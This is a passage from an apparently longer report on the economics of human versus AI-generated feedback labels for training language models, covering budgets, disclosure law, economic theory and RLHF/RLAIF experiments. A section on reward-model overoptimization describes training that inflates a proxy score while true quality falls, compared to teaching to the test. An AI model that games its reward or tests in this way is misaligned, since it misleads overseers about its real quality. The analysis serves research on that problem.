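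An equal split would give each lab about $83 million, which is 59% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in the year before its listing and 39% of what Z.ai spent. The real split is surely uneven, because ByteDance and Tencent are far larger, and compute budgets have probably grown since those accounts closed. Still, the comparison suggests that human data could take a much bigger share of the budget at a small lab than at Anthropic. Small labs would then have more to gain from cheap substitutes for human data.

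The same EconoTimes article describes a project that Mercor reported in a guide published in September 2026. Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for the further training of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba, and the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The tasks would have cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard in their interviews. A purchase of that size could noticeably improve a model at a particular kind of work, yet it would be less than 1% of Mercor's revenue for the half-year. Mercor is advertising its own product, so the gain may not be typical.

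### Does human data cost more than compute?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, estimates that human data costs about 3.1 times as much as compute. If that ratio described labs' research budgets, human labels would be their largest expense, and the case that label prices shape their alignment methods would look strong.

To estimate spending on human data in 2024, Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of major labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the reported costs of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2, all leading models released that year. They counted only the final training run behind each released model, excluding earlier research and the cost of building data centres. They state this restriction and call the computing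 for that final run "marginal" compute.

The two totals therefore cover different things. Vendor revenue includes every label sold in the year, including those the buyer only used in experiments or threw away. This waste could be large, since Lambert guesses that labs have spent millions on preference data that never reached a final model. The compute total leaves out the equivalent waste. The vendors also have customers other than AI labs. Scale AI, for example, has long worked for carmakers and the US military. However, Zhu and Kang missed small vendors and people the labs employ directly, which would lower their estimate of data spending.

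Denain and Wu's work makes it possible to correct for the missing compute. They estimated how much of each company's research computing went on final training runs, using the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in each run:

cost of a run = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. At 25% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which costs $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to vary between 15% and 35% for most training and the hourly price between $1.50 and $3, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $16.9 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate. Models spend much of this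 stage writing answers, which uses chips less efficiently. The article's main text assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for it, while the appendix gives 1% to 10%.

Even with this uncertainty, final runs were a minority of research computing at all three companies studied. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

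If human data costs 3.1 times as much as final runs, and final runs account for a share f of spending on research computing, then human data costs 3.1 × f times as much as all research computing.

| Company whose share is used | Final runs as a share of research computing | Human data relative to research computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 0.70 |

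Compute becomes the larger expense in every row. Much of MiniMax's high share comes from Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the company's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, and the ratio in the last column falls to 0.38. The true ratios for 2024 were probably lower than all of these, because scaling up Zhu and Kang's total still leaves out some research computing. Denain and Wu counted the final runs of all the models a company released in the period, while Zhu and Kang counted those of a few well-known models.

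The data-labeling vendor Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million from all its customers in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. OpenAI alone spent nearly six times as much, $5 billion, on research computing that year.

Zhu and Kang's narrow measure of compute is more appropriate for a developer that copies a known recipe. Such a developer can skip most of the experiments and pay mainly for data and one training run, so human labels could easily cost more than the training run. But it can often copy the data too, in which case it hardly needs a labeling vendor for those examples. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for use in distillation.

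### Estimates for single models

The two case studies in Zhu and Kang's article show how much such results depend on the assumed price of a label. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 samples and, by Zhu and Kang's account, $500,000 of computing. They priced each sample at $100, as if a person had labeled it, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing. But MiniMax did not publish its labeling costs, and many of its samples may have come with answers that a program could check or that another model had written. At $3.57 per sample, labeling would cost the same as the computing. At 1.8 cents, the price of a label from the cheapest AI judge, labeling all the samples would cost about $2,500.

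Zhu and Kang's other example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Its training used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At $100 per example, the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that in both cases data would still cost more than computing if their price per example were ten times too high. That is true, but a cheap AI judge costs far less than a tenth as much as a human expert, so this margin supports their conclusion only for data labeled by people.

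MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year around the release of M1, so even the hypothetical $14 million of human labels would have been only a tenth of that budget. A developer deciding whether to buy those labels would judge their importance very differently if it compared them with the cost of one run instead.

The available estimates for Meta's models cover all of post-training. Lambert guessed that it cost $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2. For Llama 3.1, a year later, he put the total above $50 million in his newsletter. He attributed this to larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people, and said the amount of preference data was similar. If he is right, Meta's post-training budget at least doubled while its purchases of preference labels hardly changed, so those labels became a smaller share of the cost.

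### How the balance looks in 2026

Data vendors' revenue and AI labs' compute spending have both grown greatly since Zhu and Kang made their estimate. In the first half of 2026, Mercor's revenue equaled 6.9% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, and Anthropic is only one of the vendors' customers.

A fairer comparison excludes the computing that serves Anthropic's users and the part of Mercor's revenue that came from outside the AI labs. Even if Anthropic had been the only lab buying from Mercor, the $559 million would have been at most an eighth of what it spent on research computing. Its actual spending with Mercor must have been well below that, though it also buys from other vendors. If its purchases from all vendors had come to $559 million, human data would have been about 3% of its operating costs.

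Zhu and Kang expected spending on data to keep growing rapidly while the growth of compute might slow. They cited growth from 2023 to 2024 by a factor of 88 for data labeling and 1.3 for compute. The factor of 88 can hardly describe the whole market, because Scale AI's $870 million in 2024 would then imply that the industry earned only a few tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Zhu and Kang note that Mercor, which had grown from almost nothing, largely drove the figure. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If three vendors quadruple their revenue and a tiny fourth one grows 340-fold, the average is 88, although the market has grown little more than fourfold.

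Anthropic's compute expense for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports nearly $10 billion for the third, a rise of more than 70% in one quarter. Mercor, a human-data vendor, forecast growth of 40% between June and December. Anthropic's total includes the compute used to serve customers, and Mercor is only one vendor, so these rates don't show how the two kinds of spending are changing across the industry, but they make it unlikely that human data is overtaking compute at the largest labs.

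If human data makes up only a small share of a lab's costs, that weakens the explanation that labs replace human labels because they can't afford them. At a 3% share, halving the price of human data would save the lab only 1.5% of its costs, so it could afford to keep human labels wherever they clearly improved the model. But the share could be small because the lab has already replaced most of its human labels with cheaper ones. The accounts don't show the price or the number of labels bought. A payment of $10 million could buy about 1.2 million routine comparisons at $8.33 each or about 47,000 judgements from physicists at $212.50 each. A lab could switch from one to the other, and greatly change its method of oversight, while spending the same amount.

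### What the rules require developers to disclose

To see such a change, outsiders would need to know how many labels a lab used, what it paid for them, and how many came from people. Governments have begun to require disclosures about training data, but mainly to benefit copyright holders and people whose personal information might be in the data.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. The summary covers post-training as well as the first stage of training. Providers list their main data sources, including datasets obtained from third parties, and state whether they used AI-generated data and which models produced it, so a reader might learn that a lab had trained on another model's answers. Providers report the size of their text data only in three broad bands: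 under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. At 1,000 tokens each, Llama 2's 1.4 million preference pairs come to 1.4 billion tokens, and a provider in the middle band could add or remove that many human labels without changing bands.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online, including data used for fine-tuning. They must disclose the number of data points, the types of labels in any labeled datasets, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether they used synthetic data. But the number can be a general range, and the law doesn't require prices, wages, or separate counts of human and AI labels. A summary listing several million data points, some purchased and some synthetic, could therefore describe a lab that relied almost wholly on people or one that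 relied almost wholly on models.

Researchers have asked companies to disclose more than the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, scores developers on how much they publish. Its first edition, in 2023, had separate indicators for the use of human labor, where data workers live, what they earn, what instructions they receive and which vendors employ them. On average, the ten developers it covered received 17% of the available points on these indicators. The 2025 edition reported that the average overall score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40, and named training data among the areas where companies disclosed least. The companies and indicators changed between editions, so part of the fall may reflect those changes.

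Labs also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's training, abilities and safety tests. These usually cover human raters only briefly. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay. It did not give wages or the number of workers or labels. OpenAI listed material from human trainers among the sources of training data in its August 2025 card for GPT-5, but did not give the amount.

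| Disclosure | Label prices | Label counts | Workers' pay | Mix of human and AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | No | Broad bands for all training data | No | Whether AI-generated data was used, and from which models |
| AB 2013 | No, only whether data was bought or licensed | A general range for all data points | No | Whether synthetic data was used |
| Transparency index, 2023 | No | No separate indicator | Scored developers on publishing wages | Scored developers on publishing their use of human labor |
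| Claude 4 and GPT-5 system cards | No | No | Anthropic's general commitment to fair pay | No proportions |

Developers usually justify withholding these details by pointing to competition. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no information on how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. EU lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning in the AI Act, under which the training summary should take account of the need to protect confidential business information.

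The argument is convincing for the labels themselves. A competitor who obtained a lab's rubrics or RL tasks could train on them and would also learn which abilities the lab was working on. Barber and Denain heard about a premium of four or five times the normal price for exclusive rights, which suggests that some labs take this risk seriously. The argument is much less convincing for aggregate figures. If a lab published its yearly payments to vendors, the typical hourly rate and the proportion of its preference labels that came from people, a competitor would learn little that it couldn't already find out from the same vendors. The safety argument is even weaker for these figures, since it's hard to see how anyone could misuse the average wage of a labeler.

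## What economic theory predicts when one kind of feedback becomes cheap

Economic theory predicts that a fall in the price of AI labels can make human labels less useful or more useful, depending on the task, so labs won't necessarily replace people with AI judges. It also predicts that heavy training on a cheap signal can improve a model at first and damage it later.

### Why expensive inputs attract invention

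In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that a change in relative prices prompts inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive", where a factor is an input to production, such as labour or machinery. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, quotes this passage as the apparent starting point for what economists call induced innovation. Human labels have become relatively expensive since 2023 because AI labels have become much cheaper. If Hicks was right, labs should be looking for methods that use fewer people.

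Economic historians have used the same argument to explain why some countries mechanised early. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites H. J. Habakkuk's claim that nineteenth-century American firms adopted machines faster than British ones because workers were scarcer. Robert Allen similarly links the spinning jenny to high British wages and suggests that it spread slowly in France and India because it saved less money there.

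The strength of the motive depends on how much a firm spends on the expensive input. In the induced innovation models of the 1960s, a firm's total gain from better technology is

g = s × g_h + (1 − s) × g_o

where g_h is the improvement in the productivity of one input, here human labels, s is that input's share of costs, and g_o is the improvement in everything else. At the 3% share used as an example in the previous section, a 10% improvement in human labeling lowers total costs by about 0.3%. The same improvement in compute and infrastructure, which made up 53% of Anthropic's operating costs, saves about 5.3%. The model therefore predicts that a large lab will put more effort into saving compute than into replacing human labels.

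This formula is crude. Acemoglu points out that the models behind it assumed that firms maximise their immediate rate of cost reduction, when a firm would normally consider its future profits. The formula also counts only money, so it leaves out the weeks a lab can save by using an LLM judge instead of waiting for a vendor's next batch of labels.

### When cheap AI labels raise the demand for people

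In his 2010 paper, Acemoglu shows that expensive labour doesn't always encourage invention. Suppose that a firm's output G depends on hours of labour L and the level of technology θ, and that technology costs C(θ). In the simplest version of the model, the supplier of the technology improves it until the extra output from a further improvement equals the extra cost. Differentiating that condition with respect to L gives

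dθ/dL = G_Lθ / (C″(θ) − G_θθ)

The denominator is positive because each further improvement costs more and adds less than the one before. The sign therefore depends on G_Lθ, the effect of better technology on the value of an extra hour of labour. Scarce labour encourages invention, as Hicks expected, if better technology makes that hour less valuable, and discourages invention if better technology makes it more valuable. Acemoglu notes that most standard models of economic growth assume the second case.

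Different kinds of feedback can be substitutes or complements. An LLM judge that can choose between two short replies is a substitute for a person's vote on the same pair, so it makes that vote less valuable. When an expert writes a rubric, the judge and the expert are complements, because a cheaper judge can apply the expert's criteria to more answers, which makes an hour spent writing them more valuable.

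Suppose a lab has $1 million for medical prompts, and each prompt needs a $300 expert-written rubric and 320 gradings. If a grading costs $4, the price worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 with a very long rubric, each prompt costs $1,580 and the lab can afford about 630 prompts. If a cheaper judge does the grading for 5 cents, each prompt costs $316 and the lab can afford about 3,160. Its spending on experts rises from about $190,000 to about $950,000, with the price of a rubric unchanged.

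Most tasks fall somewhere between these cases. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a lab splits a fixed budget equally between human and AI labels, and the price of AI labels falls by 90%. The human share of spending drops from 50% to 9% if the elasticity is a constant 2, but rises to 76% if it is a constant 0.5. If the budget isn't fixed, human labeling can grow even when substitution is fairly easy, because cheaper feedback may lead the lab to buy much more of it overall.

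The elasticity also affects which inventions are profitable. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes a price effect, which favours inventions for scarce inputs, from a market-size effect, which favours inventions for abundant ones. According to Acemoglu's 2014 paper, inventions tend to make the scarcer of two inputs more productive when the elasticity is below 1, and the more abundant one when it is above 1. For feedback, that would mean better judges for routine comparisons, where a small improvement applies to millions of labels. In fields where nobody can replace the expert, it would mean tools, such as rubrics, that make each expert hour more productive.

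Experience can make the shift hard to reverse. Atkinson and Stiglitz argued in 1969 that firms mostly improve the techniques they already use. A lab that has spent three years refining its AI judges might keep using them even if human labels became cheap again, so its current methods may partly reflect past prices.

Complementarity preserves demand for human work only if the lab insists on using that work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task, which falls with cheaper computing, and the cost of verifying the result, which rises as experts become scarcer and feedback takes longer to arrive. It predicts that firms will therefore often deploy unverified work. A lab could do the same by having a language model write its rubrics, as Gunjal and colleagues did, even if an expert would have written better ones.

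### Many biased labels or a few noisy ones

An AI label that can replace a human one may still be worse. Lambert's rule of thumb from the first section, that human preferences are noisy and AI preferences are biased, gives a simple way to calculate when human labels are worth their extra cost.

Suppose a lab wants to estimate one quantity, such as the share of users who prefer detailed medical answers to short ones. It has a budget B, and each human label costs c_h, so it can buy B/c_h of them. If individual labels have variance s_h² and no bias, the expected squared error of their average is

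human error = s_h²c_h/B

AI labels have variance s_a² and cost c_a each, but their average also misses the truth by a bias b, however many the lab buys:

AI error = b² + s_a²c_a/B

Setting the errors equal and solving for B gives the budget above which human labels are more accurate:

B* = (s_h²c_h − s_a²c_a)/b²

The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.25. Suppose both kinds of label have that variance and cost $1.30 and $0.01, the prices Banerjee and colleagues use. Then B* is $129 if the bias is 5 percentage points (b = 0.05) and $3,225 if it is 1 point (b = 0.01). The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

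| Budget | Human labels | AI labels, b = 0.05 | AI labels, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| $129 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| $1,000 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| $3,225 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| $10,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Even making AI labels free would raise B* only from $129 to $130, while halving the judge's bias would quadruple it. If this calculation is a fair guide, better judges have done more than cheaper ones to increase the use of AI feedback in recent years.

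B* applies to a single quantity, but a reward model has to learn people's preferences on many subjects. If a lab needed 10,000 independent estimates, human labels would be the better choice only for budgets above $1.29 million with the larger bias and $32.25 million with the smaller one. A smaller contract of the kind Lambert describes, at about $500,000, is well below both. The real threshold should be lower because a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so the estimates aren't independent. Researchers have measured this threshold in training experiments, which the next section covers.

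The formula also assumes that people are right on average. A hurried labeler with no medical training, who prefers the short, reassuring answer about ibuprofen, is biased in a way that more hurried labelers won't correct. With a human bias b_h and an AI bias b_a, the threshold becomes

B* = (s_h²c_h − s_a²c_a)/(b_a² − b_h²)

If the AI judge's bias is 5 points, a human bias of 3 points raises B* from $129 to $202, and a human bias of 4 points raises it to $358. If people are at least as biased as the judge, AI labels are the better choice at every budget. Careful oversight reduces human bias but costs more per label. If a physicist's judgement costs $212.50, as worked out earlier, and an AI label costs 1.8 cents, B* is about $21,000 when the judge's bias is 5 points and about $1,300 on a hard problem where its bias is 20 points.

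### Rewarding what is easy to measure

When some parts of a job are easier to measure than others, an employer who rewards the measured parts may get less of the rest. Automatic tests create this problem for AI labs too. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where their leading example is a school that pays teachers according to students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some teachers may also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

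In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested skills and untested ones, and the school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on tested and untested skills, respectively. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the burden of effort on the teacher changes, and their ratio, C₁₂/C₂₂, is how much untested teaching is lost for each extra unit of tested teaching. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and the loss is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If the loss is 1.2, the best bonus is −0.2, so the school would do better to discourage teaching to the test. If test scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

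Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder whose work is worthless without some quality that the customer can't measure, such as attention to detail. If the builder cares only about total effort, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus, even for punctuality, which is easy to measure.

The argument applies directly to labelers. If a vendor pays for each comparison, workers earn more by reading faster, and the vendor can count comparisons far more easily than it can measure care. The argument applies to model training only by analogy, since a model doesn't choose how to divide its effort among tasks. But a training step that raises a test score can make the model worse in ways the test doesn't cover, and that harm plays the same role as C₁₂/C₂₂. A small bonus corresponds to a short training run or a heavy KL penalty.

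Under this analogy, cheap checks can improve other qualities instead of crowding them out. When C₁₂ is negative, work on the tested skill makes the untested one easier, and the formula gives a larger bonus. If practice on checkable maths problems also made a model more careful about medical questions, labs should use more of it. Whether work on one skill helps or harms another is an empirical question, and it appears to have done harm in the failures described later in the report.

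Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. Labs do something similar when they train a separate specialist model for each field, as in the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe. The separation ends when labs distil the specialists into one model, which may pick up habits from the maths specialist that suit maths tests and little else.

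### How heavy training magnifies errors

The noise-and-bias formula treats bias as fixed, but reinforcement learning can increase bias because it also favours answers that score highly by mistake. It finds more of these answers as training continues, a problem researchers call overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as answers are optimized against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized answers for the proxy score and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

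They tested two ways of optimising. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

where α represents the early gain and β the later damage. (This α is unrelated to the teacher's bonus, and this β to the weight of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5. Halving β doubles both numbers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

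Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to systematic errors on unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the labeled data, the reward model would keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any gain in proxy score that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half of the gain is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops.

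Buying more labels reduces the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. Collecting new labels between rounds of training should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final score. For the five rounds that Meta used for Llama 2, that is about 1.6βd. Cheap AI labels make such frequent updates affordable, which is an advantage over human labels.

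But the proxies in this experiment learned from labels that were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. A biased AI judge would add that gap to the errors they measured.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far such errors can grow. The part of a model's expected score that comes from reward-model mistakes is at most

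√(1 + χ²) × e

where e is the reward model's typical error on the kind of answers it learned from, and χ² measures how different the trained model's answers are from those. If χ² is 3, the limit is twice the original error. If χ² is 99, it is ten times. This is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. Tang and colleagues conclude that labs can lower the limit by labeling answers closer to those of the current model, although they give no rule for how many labels to buy.

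DPO still overoptimizes, even though it dispenses with the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for the general rise and fall in quality than for the exact formula.

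Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits the achievable gain. In their model, training on M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K can improve true quality by no more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, the limit rises much more slowly than the number of labels. At the prices above, $13,000 buys 10,000 human labels or 1.3 million AI labels. If K is large enough not to matter, this 130-fold increase raises the limit by 22% when p is 1 and by 38% when p is 0.01. A modest bias in the AI labels could cancel that gain.

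Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They didn't use human preferences or train the language model itself, and they didn't test labels with a systematic bias, which is the case that matters most for AI feedback.

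### What theory leaves to measurement

The parameters in these models have to be estimated from data. Estimating the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labels would require records of how labs changed their purchases when prices moved, and labs don't publish those records. The elasticity probably also differs between qualities being judged, such as tone and medical accuracy, so a single figure for the whole industry would be of little use.

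The spillover from tested to untested qualities is easier to study. Researchers can train two copies of a model, one with extra checkable tasks and one without, and ask experts to compare the models' answers on something the checks don't cover. This requires the expensive kind of label, because the experts need enough time to judge properly.

A judge's bias is also expensive to measure. A lab needs about 400 unbiased human labels to distinguish a bias of 5 points from zero with reasonable confidence, assuming a variance of 0.25. Those labels cost $520 at $1.30 each, or $85,000 at the physicist's price. For a bias of 1 point, the lab needs about 10,000 labels, which cost $13,000 or $2.1 million. These costs are about four times B*, so a lab interested in only one quantity should use the human labels to estimate it directly. Measuring the bias is worth the cost if the judge makes the same mistake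 on many questions, because the lab can correct all of them with one set of human labels. If the bias changes from one subject to the next, or as the model's answers change during training, the lab has to keep paying people to measure it.

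## Experiments that compare human and AI labels on the same budget

On a budget of a few hundred dollars, AI-generated data can improve a small model much more than human data, because the same money buys too few human labels to make much difference. At about $13,000, human data does as well as AI data on one of the two tasks researchers have tested. It's uncertain how far these results apply to large labs, because the main experiment used small models, mostly old human datasets, and an LLM to judge the results.

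### Equal numbers of labels

An early comparison matched the number of human and AI labels but not their cost. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compare pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each for reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Both sets of labels covered the same prompts and answers, so any difference between the trained models came almost entirely from the labels. Three human raters judged the results for each case.

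| Task | Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and raters had no clear preference when they saw both models' answers side by side. AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. Raters may favour longer answers, and both kinds of training made the summaries longer. After a correction for length, AI labels were two points behind on summaries and level on helpfulness.

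The reward models differed more than the final models did. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels did so 67.8% of the time. A developer who looked only at those scores would have expected human labels to produce a clearly better final model.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 price, although PaLM 2 did the labeling. It covers two calls per pair, with the answers in opposite orders, because LLM judges tend to favour one position. The human figure comes from Google Cloud's price for labeling about 300 words. At these prices, $5,500 pays for AI labels on all of the roughly 92,000 pairs of summaries, or human labels on about 8,200 of them. AI labels would probably have been the better choice on that budget. The experiment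 can't show what a lab with $62,000 should buy, because it didn't include a model trained on 11 times as many AI labels.

Cheap AI judgements also allowed a method that would be impractical with human judges. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge score every answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, which removed the need for preference labels and a reward model. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those of a model trained with ordinary AI feedback from a judge of the same size.

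### Equal budgets

Banerjee and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared human and AI labels on the same dollar budget. They started with Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, three base models (models with no post-training) with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one to give helpful answers or to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset, then trained it on the preferences with DPO.

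The researchers took their human data from published collections. For summaries, they used TL;DR, a set of comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020. For helpfulness, they mainly used HelpSteer3, a 2025 collection of comparisons by annotators who followed written guidelines. They priced every human example at $1.30. That estimate comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, where 39,000 to 45,000 examples cost at least $60,000.

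For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote each prompt while playing a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two answers to it. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair of answers 32 times, and the majority vote became the label. Each example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summary examples |
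|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Nearly all of the synthetic budget went to repeated voting. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, so using one vote would have cut the cost per example by about 95% and changed roughly 8% of the labels. The labels might not have been worse, since agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2% when Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled judgements, though they used a much older judge.

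Banerjee and colleagues used another LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, to compare the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test cases. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, but Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting level up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen overtook their best results with synthetic data, while Olmo still fell short of its own. The noise-and-bias model in the previous section would predict both the early levelling off with AI labels and the slow, continuing gains with human ones.

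The experiment gives only a rough idea of the budget at which human data catches up with synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues report that closing the gap with human data takes a budget roughly two orders of magnitude larger, but $13,000 is only 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well. They also didn't train on HelpSteer3 at any budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000.

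Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples. It returned to its starting level at about 6,000 examples and reached 53% at 12,000, which cost $15,600.

On summaries, about 5,200 synthetic examples, costing $100, were enough for most of the improvement, while 10,000 human examples left every model below its best synthetic result. It therefore seems that synthetic data was better per example as well as per dollar, and cheaper human labels would not have changed the ranking. On helpfulness, $100 of synthetic data and $13,000 of human data contain almost the same number of examples, and the human ones were better for two of the three models. Synthetic data is attractive for that task because of its low price.

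### Combining the two sources

A lab could hope to get the best of both by splitting its money, but equal spending produces very unequal numbers. If a lab spends a share α of its budget on human examples at price c_h and the rest on synthetic examples at price c_s, then

human examples / synthetic examples = (α / (1 − α)) × (c_s / c_h)

At the prices for helpfulness data, a lab that spends 90% of its budget on human examples still gets about 14 synthetic examples for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested mixtures in which 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data. At 99%, the dataset contains about 9,900 human examples and 12,700 synthetic ones.

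These mixtures did worse than the better of the two pure datasets in nearly every case, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with mixed data and 59% with human data alone. The results come from only two runs per setting, but they agree with an earlier test by Lee and colleagues. That test trained a reward model on human and AI labels together and found no gain over human labels alone.

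Both experiments combined the labels without choosing which examples most needed a person. Targeted mixing, which the next section covers, is a different approach.

### How much the price of a human label matters

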